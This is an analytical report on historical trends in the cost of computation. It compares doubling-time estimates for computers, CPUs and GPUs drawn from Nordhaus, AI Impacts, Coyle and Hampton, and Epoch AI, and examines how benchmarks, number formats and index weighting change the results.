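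| The same | McCallum | The same, where scores exist | Linpack FLOP/s | 2.3 years |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | Koh and Magee (largely Moravec), plus newer processors | Calculators to supercomputers, then processors | MIPS | 1.6 years since 1940 |
| Wikipedia's list of costs per gigaFLOP/s | Often unclear | Cheapest known hardware, later graphics chips | FLOP/s | 1.2 years since 1961 |

The two estimates of 1.6 years share much of their data, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The 1.7-year estimate is more independent because McCallum's compilation does not appear to draw directly on Moravec's, although AI Impacts suspects that both go back to similar records. Nordhaus's later versions use McCallum's data for many machines, so the 1.7-year estimate is not independent of them. The estimates of 1.6, 1.7 and 1.6 years are therefore closer to two confirmations of one result than three, which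 is easy to miss in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* because it lists them in separate rows.

The Wikipedia list is the weakest of the six. It had only two entries from before 1990, and AI Impacts could not confirm the 2015 entry after trying for about half an hour. The price in that entry was less than a tenth of the lowest price AI Impacts could find. The list's prices since 1997 give a doubling time of 0.95 years, or about 1.15 years if the last price is raised tenfold.

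### How the unit changes the answer

McCallum's data give a doubling time of 1.7 years in MIPS, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 1.8, and 2.3 years on Linpack, with an interval of 2.0 to 2.8. The intervals do not overlap. A thousandfold improvement would take about 17 years by the first measure and 23 by the second.

Sandberg and Bostrom compared the two scores on machines that had both and found that FLOP/s grew as MIPS to the power of 0.89. Dividing 1.7 years by 0.89 gives 1.9 years, so slower growth in FLOP/s explains only about a third of the difference. The rest probably comes from the sample, because far fewer machines have a Linpack score.

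The exponent is also uncertain. The logarithms of the two scores have a correlation of 0.79, and that much scatter lowers the fitted exponent in an ordinary regression. Regressing MIPS on FLOP/s instead would imply an exponent of about 1.4, with FLOP/s growing faster than MIPS. When Sandberg and Bostrom fitted five-year periods separately, the more reliable exponents were all close to one. They also found that expensive computers had fewer FLOP/s per MIPS than cheap ones, though few machines had both scores and a price. Changing the unit can therefore alter how classes of computer compare, as well as the scale.

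Fitting computers of similar price together, within a factor of ten, comes close to separating machine classes. In McCallum's data, the doubling times for these groups ranged from 1.3 to 2.1 years, and the cheapest computers improved fastest. The pooled doubling time of 1.7 years falls inside this range, so the changing mix of machines does not push the pooled rate beyond the rates of the groups. Price groups are an imperfect substitute for classes, however, because a $100,000 machine could be a minicomputer in one decade and a server in another.

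Fits to 20-year periods varied more, clustering around 1.3, 2.6 and 1.1 years, with the slowest progress in the 1970s and 1980s. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that cheap home computers with weak processors caused the slowdown. But in Nordhaus's 2002 machine list, the shift to small computers made progress look faster. The change in ratings around 1980 that affects Nordhaus's series cannot explain the slowdown either, because these data all come from McCallum. Some of the slowdown may therefore be real.

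### From tenfold in four years to tenfold in ten or more

AI Impacts concluded in 2015 that price-performance had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous 25 years, which is a doubling every 1.2 years. In 2017, it updated its estimate for the years since 2011 to tenfold growth every 10 to 16 years, or a doubling every 3.0 to 4.8 years. The two estimates suggest that progress had become about three times slower.

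But almost everything else also differed between the two estimates. The older one mixed whole computers, processors and a few graphics chips, and mostly used measured speed. The newer one covered graphics chips and similar processors, because these were the cheapest source of computation, and used launch prices and theoretical peak speed on 32-bit numbers. AI Impacts read the range of 10 to 16 years off a graph of the cheapest chips. As a check, it tracked the 95th percentile in old copies of a website's list of the best-value graphics chips, and found that it doubled every 3.7 years. The check used a measured benchmark and the prices of the day, so peak speeds and launch prices alone do not explain the slow rate.

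Neither series shows graphics chips slowing down between 2011 and 2017. Moves from one class of hardware to a cheaper one, which only the older trend included, could explain the apparent break on their own. There is also some evidence of a real slowdown, since AI Impacts noticed a sharp drop in the last few years of Muehlhauser and Rieber's data, which contain only processors.

Those data may also overstate the growth before the drop. They show a rise of 3.5 orders of magnitude between 2000 and 2014, a doubling every 1.2 years. If the early points are prices of whole computers and the late ones are prices of bare chips, a 3.7-fold gap like that between the 2005 Dell and its processor would account for nearly 0.6 orders of magnitude of the rise, and the doubling time would be 1.4 years.

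The choice of unit again made a large difference in 2017. Measured by 64-bit speed, the same graphics chips showed no progress for five years and then became worse value. AI Impacts set this result aside because manufacturers seemed to be giving up 64-bit speed for 32-bit speed. That is reasonable for a forecast about AI, but a scientist who needed 64-bit arithmetic would have gained nothing from those chips. AI Impacts also warns that its researchers looked for mistakes mainly when a result seemed unbelievable, so the remaining errors probably favour the results they expected.

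### The case for mixing technologies

Some forecasters think moves between technologies are the main source of progress, and that leaving them out distorts the trend. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made this case in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* with a chart of calculations per second per $1,000 since 1900. On a logarithmic scale, the points follow a line that bends upward. The book's source list, under the heading *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, includes several online chronologies of computer history, a magazine article and a 1961 history of US Army computers.

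*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to recent estimates for graphics chips. Each technology improves slowly at first, speeds up and then levels off, and another takes over before it stalls. On this view, a doubling time of two or three years describes only graphics chips, and forecasters should instead follow the cheapest computation of any kind, because buyers can switch when something better arrives.

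The 1940s are the best evidence that a new kind of machine can change the cost trend. In Nordhaus's regression, the cost of computation fell 0.6% a year before 1945. Forty more years at that rate would have made computation about a fifth cheaper, but his rates for those years imply that it became about two million times cheaper. A forecaster in 1940 could not have predicted this from any amount of data on desk calculators, and using separate trends for each class of machine would have made the forecast worse by excluding electronics altogether.

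The post adds one machine to Kurzweil's chart, a $270 AMD graphics card that runs at 21.4 teraFLOP/s, and finds it close to the old curve. The curve is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Its doubling time is 0.93 years in 2023 and keeps getting shorter. The post projects that price-performance will rise about 1,000-fold by 2030, compared with about tenfold on an ordinary exponential trend.

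The two numbers from the curve are inconsistent, because a constant doubling time of 0.93 years gives only a 180-fold rise in seven years, not a 1,000-fold rise. To reach 1,000-fold, the growth rate would have to increase by nearly 8% a year. Extending the same curve back to 1990 gives a doubling time of about 12 years, whereas Nordhaus measured 0.93 years for that period. The post describes the 1,000-fold figure as rough and the curve as fitted by eye, and one commenter asked how the curve could lead to that figure.

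Evidence since 2023 is also unfavourable to a doubling time of 0.93 years. In Epoch AI's sales series, price-performance rose about 2.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, while doubling at that rate would have produced a nearly eightfold rise. The series is an imperfect test because it covers the chips that AI companies bought, not the cheapest card in a shop, but the gap is large.

Another commenter on the post, a former chip designer, used Wikipedia's list to time each hundredfold improvement. The first took six years, from 1997 to 2003, the second took nine, and the third, which ended with the same AMD card, took eleven. The implied doubling times are 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years. Kurzweil's argument applies to this kind of series, which follows the best hardware at each date and includes a move to graphics chips. The list's prices are doubtful, but they show growth slowing, the opposite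 of what his argument implies.

Other commenters pointed to physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. The post's author answered that the price of a chip can fall even if its speed does not improve. NVIDIA had some room to cut prices in 2023, when it reportedly kept 80–90% of the price of its AI chips as profit. AMD, which made the card on the chart, had much less room, with an operating income of about $0.4 billion on $23 billion of revenue. Cutting profit margins can lower prices only once, while the curve requires faster improvement every year.

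### A statistical test of faster-than-exponential growth

Whether the long-run line bends is a question that statistics can address. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, used Koh and Magee's data on computing, storage and data transmission, with one series for performance and one for performance per dollar in each field. They kept only the record-setting machines. Their main model is

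y(t) = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

where y is performance, α and β set the level and pace, and λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero this becomes an ordinary exponential. Differentiating the logarithm of y gives the doubling time at any date:

doubling time = 0.693 × [1 + λ(α + βt)] / β

The doubling time is a straight line in t with a slope of 0.693λ. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero, when the predicted performance becomes infinite. With λ at −0.05, a doubling time of two years would reach zero in 58 years.

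They also allowed for errors that persist from one year to the next. λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so they rejected a constant doubling time. The estimated dates of infinite performance were too uncertain to be useful, and they note that growth must change before then because infinite performance is impossible.

Rejecting one straight line is much easier than showing that growth keeps accelerating. Nagy and colleagues also fitted Kurzweil's double exponential and two straight segments with different slopes. On a score that penalizes extra parameters, the two segments did better than the main model in five of the six series, and the double exponential did worse than the main model in four. The differences were too small to choose among the three models, which nearly coincide over the historical data but give very different forecasts.

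For computing, a single change of slope is a plausible explanation of the curvature, because Nordhaus found one in the mid-1940s. The years before that change affect the curvature most and have the poorest data. Moravec writes in a caption that machines had made calculation a thousand times faster than manual methods by 1940, while Nordhaus estimates that the calculators of the 1920s and 1930s improved on skilled clerks by perhaps a factor of ten. A lower estimate of prewar progress makes the later acceleration look greater.

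After 1945, progress in Nordhaus's data slowed until the mid-1980s rather than accelerating steadily. It was fastest in 1985–1995, long after the microprocessor appeared in 1971. Nordhaus notes that the gains of the last three decades in his data came from improving one technology, the stored-program computer with Intel-style microprocessors. New technologies were clearly essential to progress in the 1940s, but the record rate of 1985–1995 was reached without one.

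### Choosing the best machine afterward

A chart of the best machine in each era also depends on who chooses the machines, and when. The 2023 post uses the $270 AMD card, which gives about 50% more 32-bit computation per dollar than the more powerful $1,600 NVIDIA RTX 4090, but either could represent its year. If the compiler picks the best-value machine for recent years, where data are plentiful, and whatever machine has a surviving price for earlier years, the line becomes too steep. Instead of choosing by eye, Nagy and colleagues include every machine that beats all earlier ones in their dataset, though this rule still misses cheap machines that nobody recorded.

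Record series are also sensitive to single errors. If someone compiling the data enters a price that is too low, the machine becomes a false record and excludes every later machine that fails to beat it. Nagy and colleagues removed one such risk by dropping a large 2001 AlphaServer system after Magee confirmed that its data were wrong.

The number format can change the result by more than the choice of machine. The post lists the RTX 4090's 8-bit speed as 82.58 teraFLOP/s. A commenter pointed out that this is the chip's general 32-bit and 16-bit speed, and that its specialized circuits can reach 661 teraFLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, or 1,321 when they skip certain zeros. The highest figure is 16 times the one in the post. If a data series switched from general speeds to these highest speeds over ten years, it would gain 0.12 orders of magnitude a year from that change alone, enough to make a true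 doubling time of 2.5 years appear to be 1.25 years.

Comparing machines by speed per thousand dollars also hides the fact that buyers cannot always switch from one class to another. The figure for Blue Horizon describes one fifty-thousandth of the supercomputer, which nobody could buy. A household could not buy a share of a 1950s mainframe when mainframes had the best price-performance, and a laboratory with a problem that needs a fast network cannot replace its supercomputer with thousands of separate graphics cards. A line that jumps between classes describes the costs of a buyer who can switch classes every time the line does.

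Forecasting with such a line also requires an estimate of when the next jump will come and how large it will be. Nordhaus divides the history of computing into seven stages, from manual calculation to the microprocessor. The six transitions between them took place over more than a century and had very unequal effects on cost, and the last was in 1971. The move to graphics chips could count as a seventh transition, but these chips use the same kind of transistors as the processors they replaced.

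## Central and graphics processors, separately and combined

Nordhaus's data end in 2006, around the time programmers began to use graphics chips for general computing. Coyle and Hampton, of the Bennett Institute for Public Policy in Cambridge, extended his method to 2022. They estimated separate trends for central processors and graphics chips, then combined them in three indexes. They wanted to know whether slower progress in computing could explain weak productivity growth in many countries since the mid-2000s.

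### One task or many at once

Their performance scores come from the SPEC benchmarks, which time real programs. The integer programs include compilers, route planning and chess, and the floating-point programs include weather forecasting and molecular dynamics. Each group has two kinds of score, which SPEC, the non-profit organization behind the tests, defines as follows:

speed = reference time / time taken

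rate = number of copies × reference time / time taken

The reference time is how long the program takes on a fixed older machine. In SPEC's example, a computer finishes one copy of a program in 354 seconds against a reference time of 1,775, for a speed score of 5.0. It runs eight copies of a smaller version in 542 seconds against a reference time of 1,592, for a rate score of 23.5. The score for a whole suite is the geometric mean of its programs' scores.

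The two scores are proportional on a processor with one core but can diverge on one with several. Munafo (2022), in *The SPEC Benchmarks*, compares this to a restaurant where five chefs can cook five omelettes in the time one chef needs for one, but cannot make a single omelette any faster. After about 2004, manufacturers improved their chips largely by adding cores. The table shows performance doubling times calculated from Coyle and Hampton's regressions, before adjusting for price.

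| Test | Up to 2005 | 2005–2015 | After 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer speed | 2.4 years | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| Integer rate | 2.5 years | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Floating-point speed | 2.2 years | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Floating-point rate | 3.5 years | 2.1 | 3.9 |

After 2005, progress was faster for users with many independent tasks than for users waiting for a single task. Coyle and Hampton's main result is the average of the four tests, so it describes a user halfway between the two.

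### Linking three versions of the test

The scores come from the suites of 2000, 2006 and 2017, which have different programs and different scales. Coyle and Hampton chain them with Munafo's formula:

converted score = new score × (linking machine's old score / its new score)

For example, a Cisco server scored 9.86 on the 2017 integer speed test and 83 on the 2006 version. A machine that scores 19.72 on the 2017 test is twice as fast as the Cisco server, so its converted 2006 score is 166.

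SPEC states that no formula can convert results between suites, because the programs and their demands on the hardware differ. Munafo shows that a conversion depends on which machine is used to link the suites. For floating-point speed, one point on the 2006 suite equals 147 points on the 2000 suite if the link is a Sun workstation from 1995, but 171 if it is a newer Fujitsu Siemens model. That 16% difference hardly matters over two decades, but Munafo suggests allowing for an error of a factor of two either way. Over the seven years from 2015 to 2022, a factor of two comes to 0.043 orders of magnitude a year, three times the average progress that Coyle and Hampton found for those years.

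Extending the series will require another link, from the 2017 suite to the new suite of 52 programs that SPEC (2026) released in May. SPEC retired the 2017 suite on November 17. Between August 10 and November 2, it accepted new results on the old suite only together with results on the new one for the same configuration. Researchers should therefore be able to average over many machines tested on both suites instead of relying on one.

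### Matching scores to prices

The prices come from the websites PassMark, TechPowerUp and CPU-World. PassMark appears to collect its prices from Amazon and eBay, and Coyle and Hampton took them from archived pages roughly a year apart. Contributors to TechPowerUp and CPU-World enter launch prices. Where the sources disagree, Coyle and Hampton use the average, so a data point may be a launch price, a later retail price or a mixture. For a machine with several processors, they multiply the price of one by the number of processors, which they say probably overstates the cost.

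Only a small part of the sample has a price. The regression for integer rate performance has 7,921 observations, but the cost regression has 299. Manufacturers also use SPEC mainly to showcase high-end servers, so the results may not hold for personal computers or phones.

Coyle and Hampton convert the prices to 2021 dollars and spread them over time using Nordhaus's interest and depreciation rates. They fit a spline regression like Nordhaus's, with knots at 2005 and 2015. Unlike Nordhaus, they price only the processor, not the whole computer.

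### The results as doubling times

The paper gives its rates of decline as percentages per year, but they are slopes of base-10 logarithms multiplied by 100. The average for central processors from 2000 to 2005 is 19.5, or 0.195 orders of magnitude a year. This means that cost fell by 36% a year, which is equivalent to a natural logarithmic rate of 45%, the kind Nordhaus reports.

The label makes the slowdown look much larger than it was. Compared with Nordhaus's rate of 60.8% for 1995 to 2006, a rate of 19.5% would suggest that progress slowed by two thirds, while the correct rate of 45% suggests a slowdown of about a quarter. Treating the average of 1.4 for 2015 to 2022 as a natural logarithmic rate would give a doubling time of 49 years instead of 21.

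| Price-performance doubling time | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer speed | 2.7 years | 4.8 | 13 |
| Integer rate | 1.2 years | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Floating-point speed | 1.9 years | 3.6 | none (cost doubles in 5.0) |
| Floating-point rate | 1.2 years | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| Central processors, average slope | 1.5 years | 3.4 | 21 |
| Graphics chips | – | 2.1 (from 2006) | 3.7 |

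The graphics chip estimates come from the 470 chips in Epoch AI's dataset, with performance measured as peak speed on 32-bit numbers. They also confirm that the slopes are in base 10, because natural logarithmic rates would give doubling times of 4.9 and 8.5 years, while Epoch AI's single line through the same chips gives 2.46 years.

The slopes imply that from 2000 to 2022, a unit of computation on a central processor became about 15 times cheaper when measured by the floating-point speed test and about 530 times cheaper when measured by the integer rate test.

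### Did progress in central processors nearly stop?

The 21-year doubling time for 2015 to 2022 depends heavily on the floating-point speed test, on which cost rose. Without that test, the average slope gives a doubling time of 7.7 years.

Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand for AI and other scientific computing, along with chip shortages after 2020, may have raised the cost. But a processor has the same price whichever test it runs, so a price rise should affect all four series, and cost fell in the other three. Differences between the samples might explain the result, although the two speed tests have almost the same number of priced observations (204 and 208). Slow hardware progress doesn't explain it, because floating-point speed grew faster than integer speed in the full sample.

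A poor link between the 2006 and 2017 suites is a more likely cause. The Cisco server's conversion factor is 1.3 for floating-point speed but between 7 and 10 for the other three tests. Its rate score on the 2006 integer tests was 18 times its speed score, so it probably had many cores. The 2017 speed tests run one copy of each program, which can use several cores. If the Cisco benefited greatly from this, the converted scores of processors with fewer cores would be too low, making their computation look more expensive than it is. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation, but a second linking machine with fewer cores would provide a simple check.

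The position of the knots matters as much. In a robustness check, Coyle and Hampton put them at 2006, 2013 and 2017. The average then shows no clear progress from 2013 to 2017, but afterwards recovers to 0.064 orders of magnitude a year, a doubling every 4.7 years. Weighted by time, these two rates imply a doubling time of about 7.6 years for 2015 to 2022, even with the floating-point speed test included. Keeping the outliers in the sample or using an interest rate that falls over time would also be reasonable, and either choice shortens the 21-year doubling time to 15 years.

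The published confidence interval for the 2015–2022 average runs from 0.3 to 2.5 in the paper's units, or doubling times of 12 to 94 years. The formula for four independent estimates gives this interval, but the four tests share many of the same chips and prices, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. For work that can use all of a processor's cores, the two rate tests support a doubling time of roughly six to seven years.

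### When the slowdown began

According to the working paper's abstract, the decline in cost has slowed since the mid-2010s, "but not earlier". In the journal version, *21st century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) date the slowdown to 2010 instead. The date matters to their argument because a slowdown that began years after productivity growth weakened could not have caused that weakening.

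But in the main regression the average doubling time more than doubles at 2005, from 1.5 to 3.4 years. The change is statistically significant on three of the four tests. The regression with the other knots fits their conclusion better, because its doubling time rises only from 2.0 to 2.4 years at 2006 and the sharp slowdown comes at 2013.

On the rate tests, performance grew faster after 2005, so a slowdown in hardware performance does not explain the break at that year. Either prices stopped falling as quickly, or the priced sample shifted toward more expensive machines. The sample is too small, and its prices too mixed, to show whether progress slowed in 2005 or several years later.

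### Three ways to combine the two kinds of chip

To estimate the cost of computation on central and graphics processors together, Coyle and Hampton needed to know how much people used each. They found no data on this, so they assumed three paths for the weight of graphics processors. In the low-growth index, the weight starts at 1% in 2006 and grows by 10% a year. In the high-growth index, it grows by 30% a year. The third index bases the weight on a linear trend in graphics processors' share of supercomputer performance in the TOP500 list. Spending data would be a better basis, but for AI chips they start only in 2023.

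| Index | Graphics chip weight at the end | Yearly decline in cost, 2015–2022 (orders of magnitude) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central processors only | 0% | 0.014 | 21 years |
| Low-growth | 5% | 0.019 | 16 years |
| TOP500 weights | 45% | 0.059 | 5.1 years |
| High-growth | 50% | 0.083 | 3.6 years |
| Graphics chips only | 100% | 0.081 | 3.7 years |

The high-growth index falls slightly faster than graphics chips alone, even though half or more of its weight is on central processors for nearly the whole period. An average of two rates cannot lie outside them. The index can, because it averages the levels of the two cost series, and its weights change:

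log index = (1 − w) × C + w × G

C and G are the base-10 logarithms of the two costs, and w is the weight of graphics chips. As w rises, the index moves from C toward G. If G is lower than C, the index falls even in a year when neither cost changes.

Coyle and Hampton set both series to one in January 2006, so C and G start at zero. By 2015, C was −0.81 and G was −1.28, so the cost on graphics chips was about a third of that on central processors. By 2021, C was −0.89 and G was −1.77, and the cost on central processors was more than seven times that on graphics chips. Over those six years, the high-growth weight rose from 11% to 51%. The formula gives −0.86 for 2015 and −1.34 for 2021, a fall of 0.080 a year, which is close to the published 0.083. Cheaper chips account for only about 0.031 of this, and the other 0.049 comes from moving weight to the graphics series, which had become cheaper.

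This is the same composition effect as in the earlier example of two classes with equal progress, and the robustness check with the other knots closely matches that example. From 2017 to 2022, central processors improved by 0.064 orders of magnitude a year and graphics chips by 0.062, while the high-growth index fell by 0.127, about twice as fast as either.

### Why the starting year matters

Switching from one kind of chip to the other can produce a real gain, but measuring it requires knowing what the same work costs on both. Coyle and Hampton's data do not show this, because they use SPEC scores for central processors and theoretical peak speeds for graphics chips. Setting both series to one in 2006 amounts to assuming that computation cost the same on either chip that year.

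The table repeats the calculation for the high-growth weights between 2015 and 2021, changing only the year in which the two costs are assumed to be equal.

| Year in which the two costs are set equal | Yearly decline in the index (orders of magnitude) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.080 | 3.8 years |
| 2015 | 0.048 | 6.3 years |
| 2021 | 0.021 | 14 years |

The assumption could also make the index fall too slowly. If computation on a graphics chip already cost a tenth as much in 2006, the index would fall by 0.148 orders of magnitude a year, and the doubling time would be 2.0 years.

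The doubling time also depends on the kind of average used. The published rates fit an average of logarithms. But if the weights are shares of computation, as they are in the TOP500 version, the average cost of a computation is the weighted average of the costs, not of their logarithms. With the high-growth weights and a common start in 2006, price-performance based on that average doubles every 5.9 years instead of every 3.8.

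Averaging the yearly changes in the two costs, instead of their levels, avoids the problem. The starting year then has no effect, and the result always lies between the two component rates. With the high-growth weights, the index falls by 0.031 a year, a doubling time of 9.7 years. The order of the indexes also changes. If the TOP500 weight rose steadily from zero in 2006 to 45% in 2021, that index would fall by 0.038 a year, faster than the high-growth one, because it gives graphics chips a larger weight for most of the period. This method leaves out any gain from switching between processor types, so it measures progress in the chips themselves better than it measures users' savings.

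Hampton (2023), in *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle*, summarizes the combined results for a general audience. Computation became about 100 times cheaper after 2000 with the low-growth weights and nearly 300 times cheaper with the high-growth weights. Most of the difference comes from the moving weights and the common start in 2006, so the lower figure is safer to quote.

### The comparison with official prices

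Coyle and Hampton conclude that official statistics understate progress in computing. The producer price index they use fell by 2.6, 2.2 and 1.4 in the three periods, also in base-10 units, so it took 11 to 22 years to halve. Up to 2015, the cost of computation on central processors fell several times faster than the index. From 2015 to 2022, that cost also fell by an average of 1.4, and the difference from the index was no longer statistically significant.

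But the index is a poor match for processors. FRED's *Producer Price Index by Industry*, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's copy of the series, describes it as covering "other" semiconductor devices, such as transistors, diodes and wafers. The index stood at 55 in December 2025, compared with 100 in June 1981. If it included the price of a constant-quality microprocessor, it would have fallen much further over those 44 years.

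The producer price index for microprocessors, which Byrne and his colleagues used in their study of Intel, fell 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, faster than the 36% that Coyle and Hampton's average implies for 2000 to 2005. From 2004 to 2013 it fell about 18% a year, close to the 19% their average implies for 2005 to 2015. Adjusting the official index for general inflation would bring the later rates even closer or reverse their order. The case for a large error in the official index is much stronger for the years after 2009, when the index nearly stopped falling.

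The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors* has since announced a correction for bias in the hedonic estimates for desktop, notebook and server processors, starting with the January 2024 data. Comparisons with later official figures will therefore test a differently calculated index.

### Renting computation instead of buying it

Many organizations rent computing from a cloud provider instead of buying chips. Coyle and Hampton updated an earlier UK price series for two popular sizes of Amazon virtual machine, "large" and "xlarge", to cover 2010 to 2022. They took the hourly price without a long-term contract, adjusted it for general inflation, and divided it by the performance improvements that Amazon announced in press releases.

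Prices fell fastest around the end of 2013, when new competitors entered the UK market, and more slowly from the mid-2010s. Hampton reports that prices adjusted for performance were less than a tenth of their level a decade earlier. A tenfold fall in ten years means a doubling time of 3.0 years, much shorter than the main regression's estimate for central processors after 2015. But that decade includes the 2013 price cuts, which probably came at least partly from a one-off fall in profit margins.

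The adjustment for performance also relies on the seller's own claims, and large customers often negotiate discounts from the hourly price. The price of cloud services for US businesses was broadly flat in the years before 2023, according to a separate index by Fleming that Coyle and Hampton cite. A cloud bill also covers buildings, electricity, networks and staff, whose costs fall much more slowly than those of chips, if they fall at all.

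## Trends in graphics chip specifications and launch prices

Manufacturers publish the peak speed of almost every graphics chip, and online databases list launch prices for many of them, so researchers can calculate price-performance without running benchmarks. Studies that fit a straight line to such data, including the 470 chips that Coyle and Hampton used, report doubling times from 1.5 to 5.1 years. Much of the disagreement comes from which number format a study uses, because a recent chip can multiply 16-bit numbers many times faster than 32-bit numbers.

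### Epoch AI's 470 chips

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI built their 2022 dataset from two older ones, one from the Median Group with 223 chips and one from a 2019 academic study with 413. After removing duplicates and chips from before 2006, they had 470 chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. Performance is peak speed on 32-bit numbers (FP32), except in the second row below.

| Sample | Chips | Doubling time (95% interval) | Yearly gain per dollar |
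|---|---|---|---|
| All chips | 470 | 2.46 years (2.24–2.72) | 33% |
| Chips with a 16-bit speed (FP16) | 91 | 2.30 years (1.69–3.62) | 35% |
| Chips common in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 years (1.54–3.13) | 40% |
| Best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 years (2.54–3.52) | 26% |

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu dropped the Median Group's pre-2006 figures because they could not check them. Of the 15 chips from those years that they looked up, 14 had no published speed.

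They do not interpret the 2.07-year doubling time for machine-learning chips as faster progress in hardware. The recent machine-learning chips in their data are among the best value available, while the older ones are closer to average. Laboratories may have spent more on better chips as the field grew. The trend for the chips laboratories bought would then rise faster than the trend for chips in general, a composition effect within a single class of machine.

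The shift would not have to be large. The two slopes are 0.146 and 0.122 orders of magnitude a year, so the difference adds up to a factor of 1.7 over ten years. Moving from average chips to ones with 1.7 times the average price-performance over that time would explain the whole difference. With only 26 chips, the difference may also be due to chance, since 2.46 years is well within the interval.

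The best-value chips improved more slowly than the average chip. At these rates, the gap between them narrowed by about a factor of two over 15 years. Epoch AI calls the difference in rates statistically significant, but the evidence is borderline. The two slopes would be about two standard errors apart if the samples were independent, but the 57 chips are also among the 470.

Missing prices can bias any study of this kind. Epoch AI had speeds for 1,848 chips but both speeds and prices for only 470, and the chips with prices tended to be faster. Speed grew at nearly the same rate in both groups, so the missing prices probably did not distort the performance side of the trend.

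Hobbhahn and Besiroglu conclude that a doubling time below two years or above three is implausible. This range is reasonable for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic over the whole period, although Coyle and Hampton's spline through the same chips suggests slower progress after 2015.

### Why earlier estimates differed

The Median Group's 2018 estimate of 1.5 years deserves little weight. The Median Group made corrections after Epoch AI reported problems with the estimate, but Epoch AI's comparison tables still list 1.5 years. The estimate also shares many chips with Epoch AI's dataset, so the two are not independent measurements of the same trend.

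Asya Bergal's *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (AI Impacts, 2020) is at the slow end of the estimates. Epoch AI lists its doubling times as 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 3.0 for 16-bit arithmetic and 1.8 for 16-bit fused multiply-add, an operation that multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. Bergal concluded that the price per FLOPS fell tenfold in about 17, 10 and 5 years respectively, which corresponds to doubling times of 5.1, 3.0 and 1.5 years.

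Using launch prices, Bergal found that 32-bit cost fell tenfold every 12.5 years, a doubling time of 3.8 years. Using the prices at which shops later sold the chips, Bergal found a tenfold fall every 17 years. For this retail series, Bergal collected 38,138 price points for 352 chips from PassMark and removed the cheapest 5% in each short period to exclude one-off bargains. The difference in starting dates explains only a small part of the gap, because launch prices from 2011 onwards still gave 13.5 years. Cryptocurrency miners pushed up chip prices in 2017, but ending the retail series at the end of 2016 only reduced its figure from 17 years to 16.

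Bergal also tracked the cheapest computation available rather than the average chip, so the fairest comparison is between the 3.8 years from launch prices and Epoch AI's 2.95 years for the best-value chips. This gap is considerably smaller than the apparent one between 5.1 and 2.46 years. Different end dates explain some of the remaining gap. Bergal found no improvement in the best launch price between 2017 and the start of 2020, while Epoch AI's data continue to 2021 and include later cards such as NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 3080, which has more than twice the 32-bit speed of the RTX 2080 Ti from 2018.

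The 1.5-year doubling time for fused multiply-add reflects a change in chip design. In 2017 NVIDIA introduced tensor cores, circuits that do only this operation, on small blocks of numbers. Bergal found that some chips with tensor cores improved on existing price-performance by about half an order of magnitude. Spread over the five years of data, that improvement adds about 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, which is the whole difference between the fused multiply-add trend (0.2) and the ordinary 16-bit trend (0.1). Bergal suggests that 16-bit performance was catching up as manufacturers devoted more of the chip to it, and that this may not reflect more fundamental progress. Epoch AI objects that the fused multiply-add trend uses only nine data points.

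Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.46 years suggests faster past progress than Cotra thought. Cotra estimated that effective performance per dollar had doubled every three to four years from about 2008 to 2018. Epoch AI describes its result as very well in line with Cotra's assumed doubling time of 2.5 years, but that assumption was a forecast for the years around 2025, so the two agree only if the past rate continues.

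### What 32-bit speed leaves out

Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but they take less memory to store, and the circuits that process them take up less space on the chip. Neural networks tolerate the loss of precision well, so AI developers have moved to shorter formats. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that, compared with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip, tensor cores were on average about 8 times as fast on 16-bit numbers, 13 times as fast on 8-bit integers and 18 times as fast on 4-bit integers. On NVIDIA's H100, they were 15 times as fast on 16-bit numbers and 30 times as fast on 8-bit numbers.

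In this study, 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years, so an eightfold gain equals about seven years of progress at that rate. The gain comes from both the special circuits and the shorter numbers. It is not available for every task, because developers often train models in more precise formats than they use to run them.

The 2023 study nevertheless measures price-performance by 32-bit speed, and finds that it doubles every 2.1 years for 33 machine-learning chips, with a 90% interval of 1.6 to 2.9 years. The study acknowledges that this measure is biased against specialized chips, and machine-learning chips look like worse value than ordinary graphics cards by it. Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues (2023) republish Epoch AI's data for a general audience in *GPU computational performance per dollar*, and similarly warn that AI training uses lower precision.

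The study also mixes two kinds of price. Where launch prices exist, it adjusts them for inflation and spreads them over two years. Google's TPUs and some other chips have no launch price, so the study uses their July 2023 rental price on Google's cloud and assumes that 40% of it is profit. A different assumed margin would change the estimated costs of only these chips, which would change the slope of the trend if they are mostly recent.

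Epoch AI's later catalogue covers over 180 chips. It includes graphics chips and TPUs that have been used to train a notable model or that a major cloud company rents out for machine learning. Because the catalogue reflects what buyers chose, the same shift toward better chips could affect its trends.

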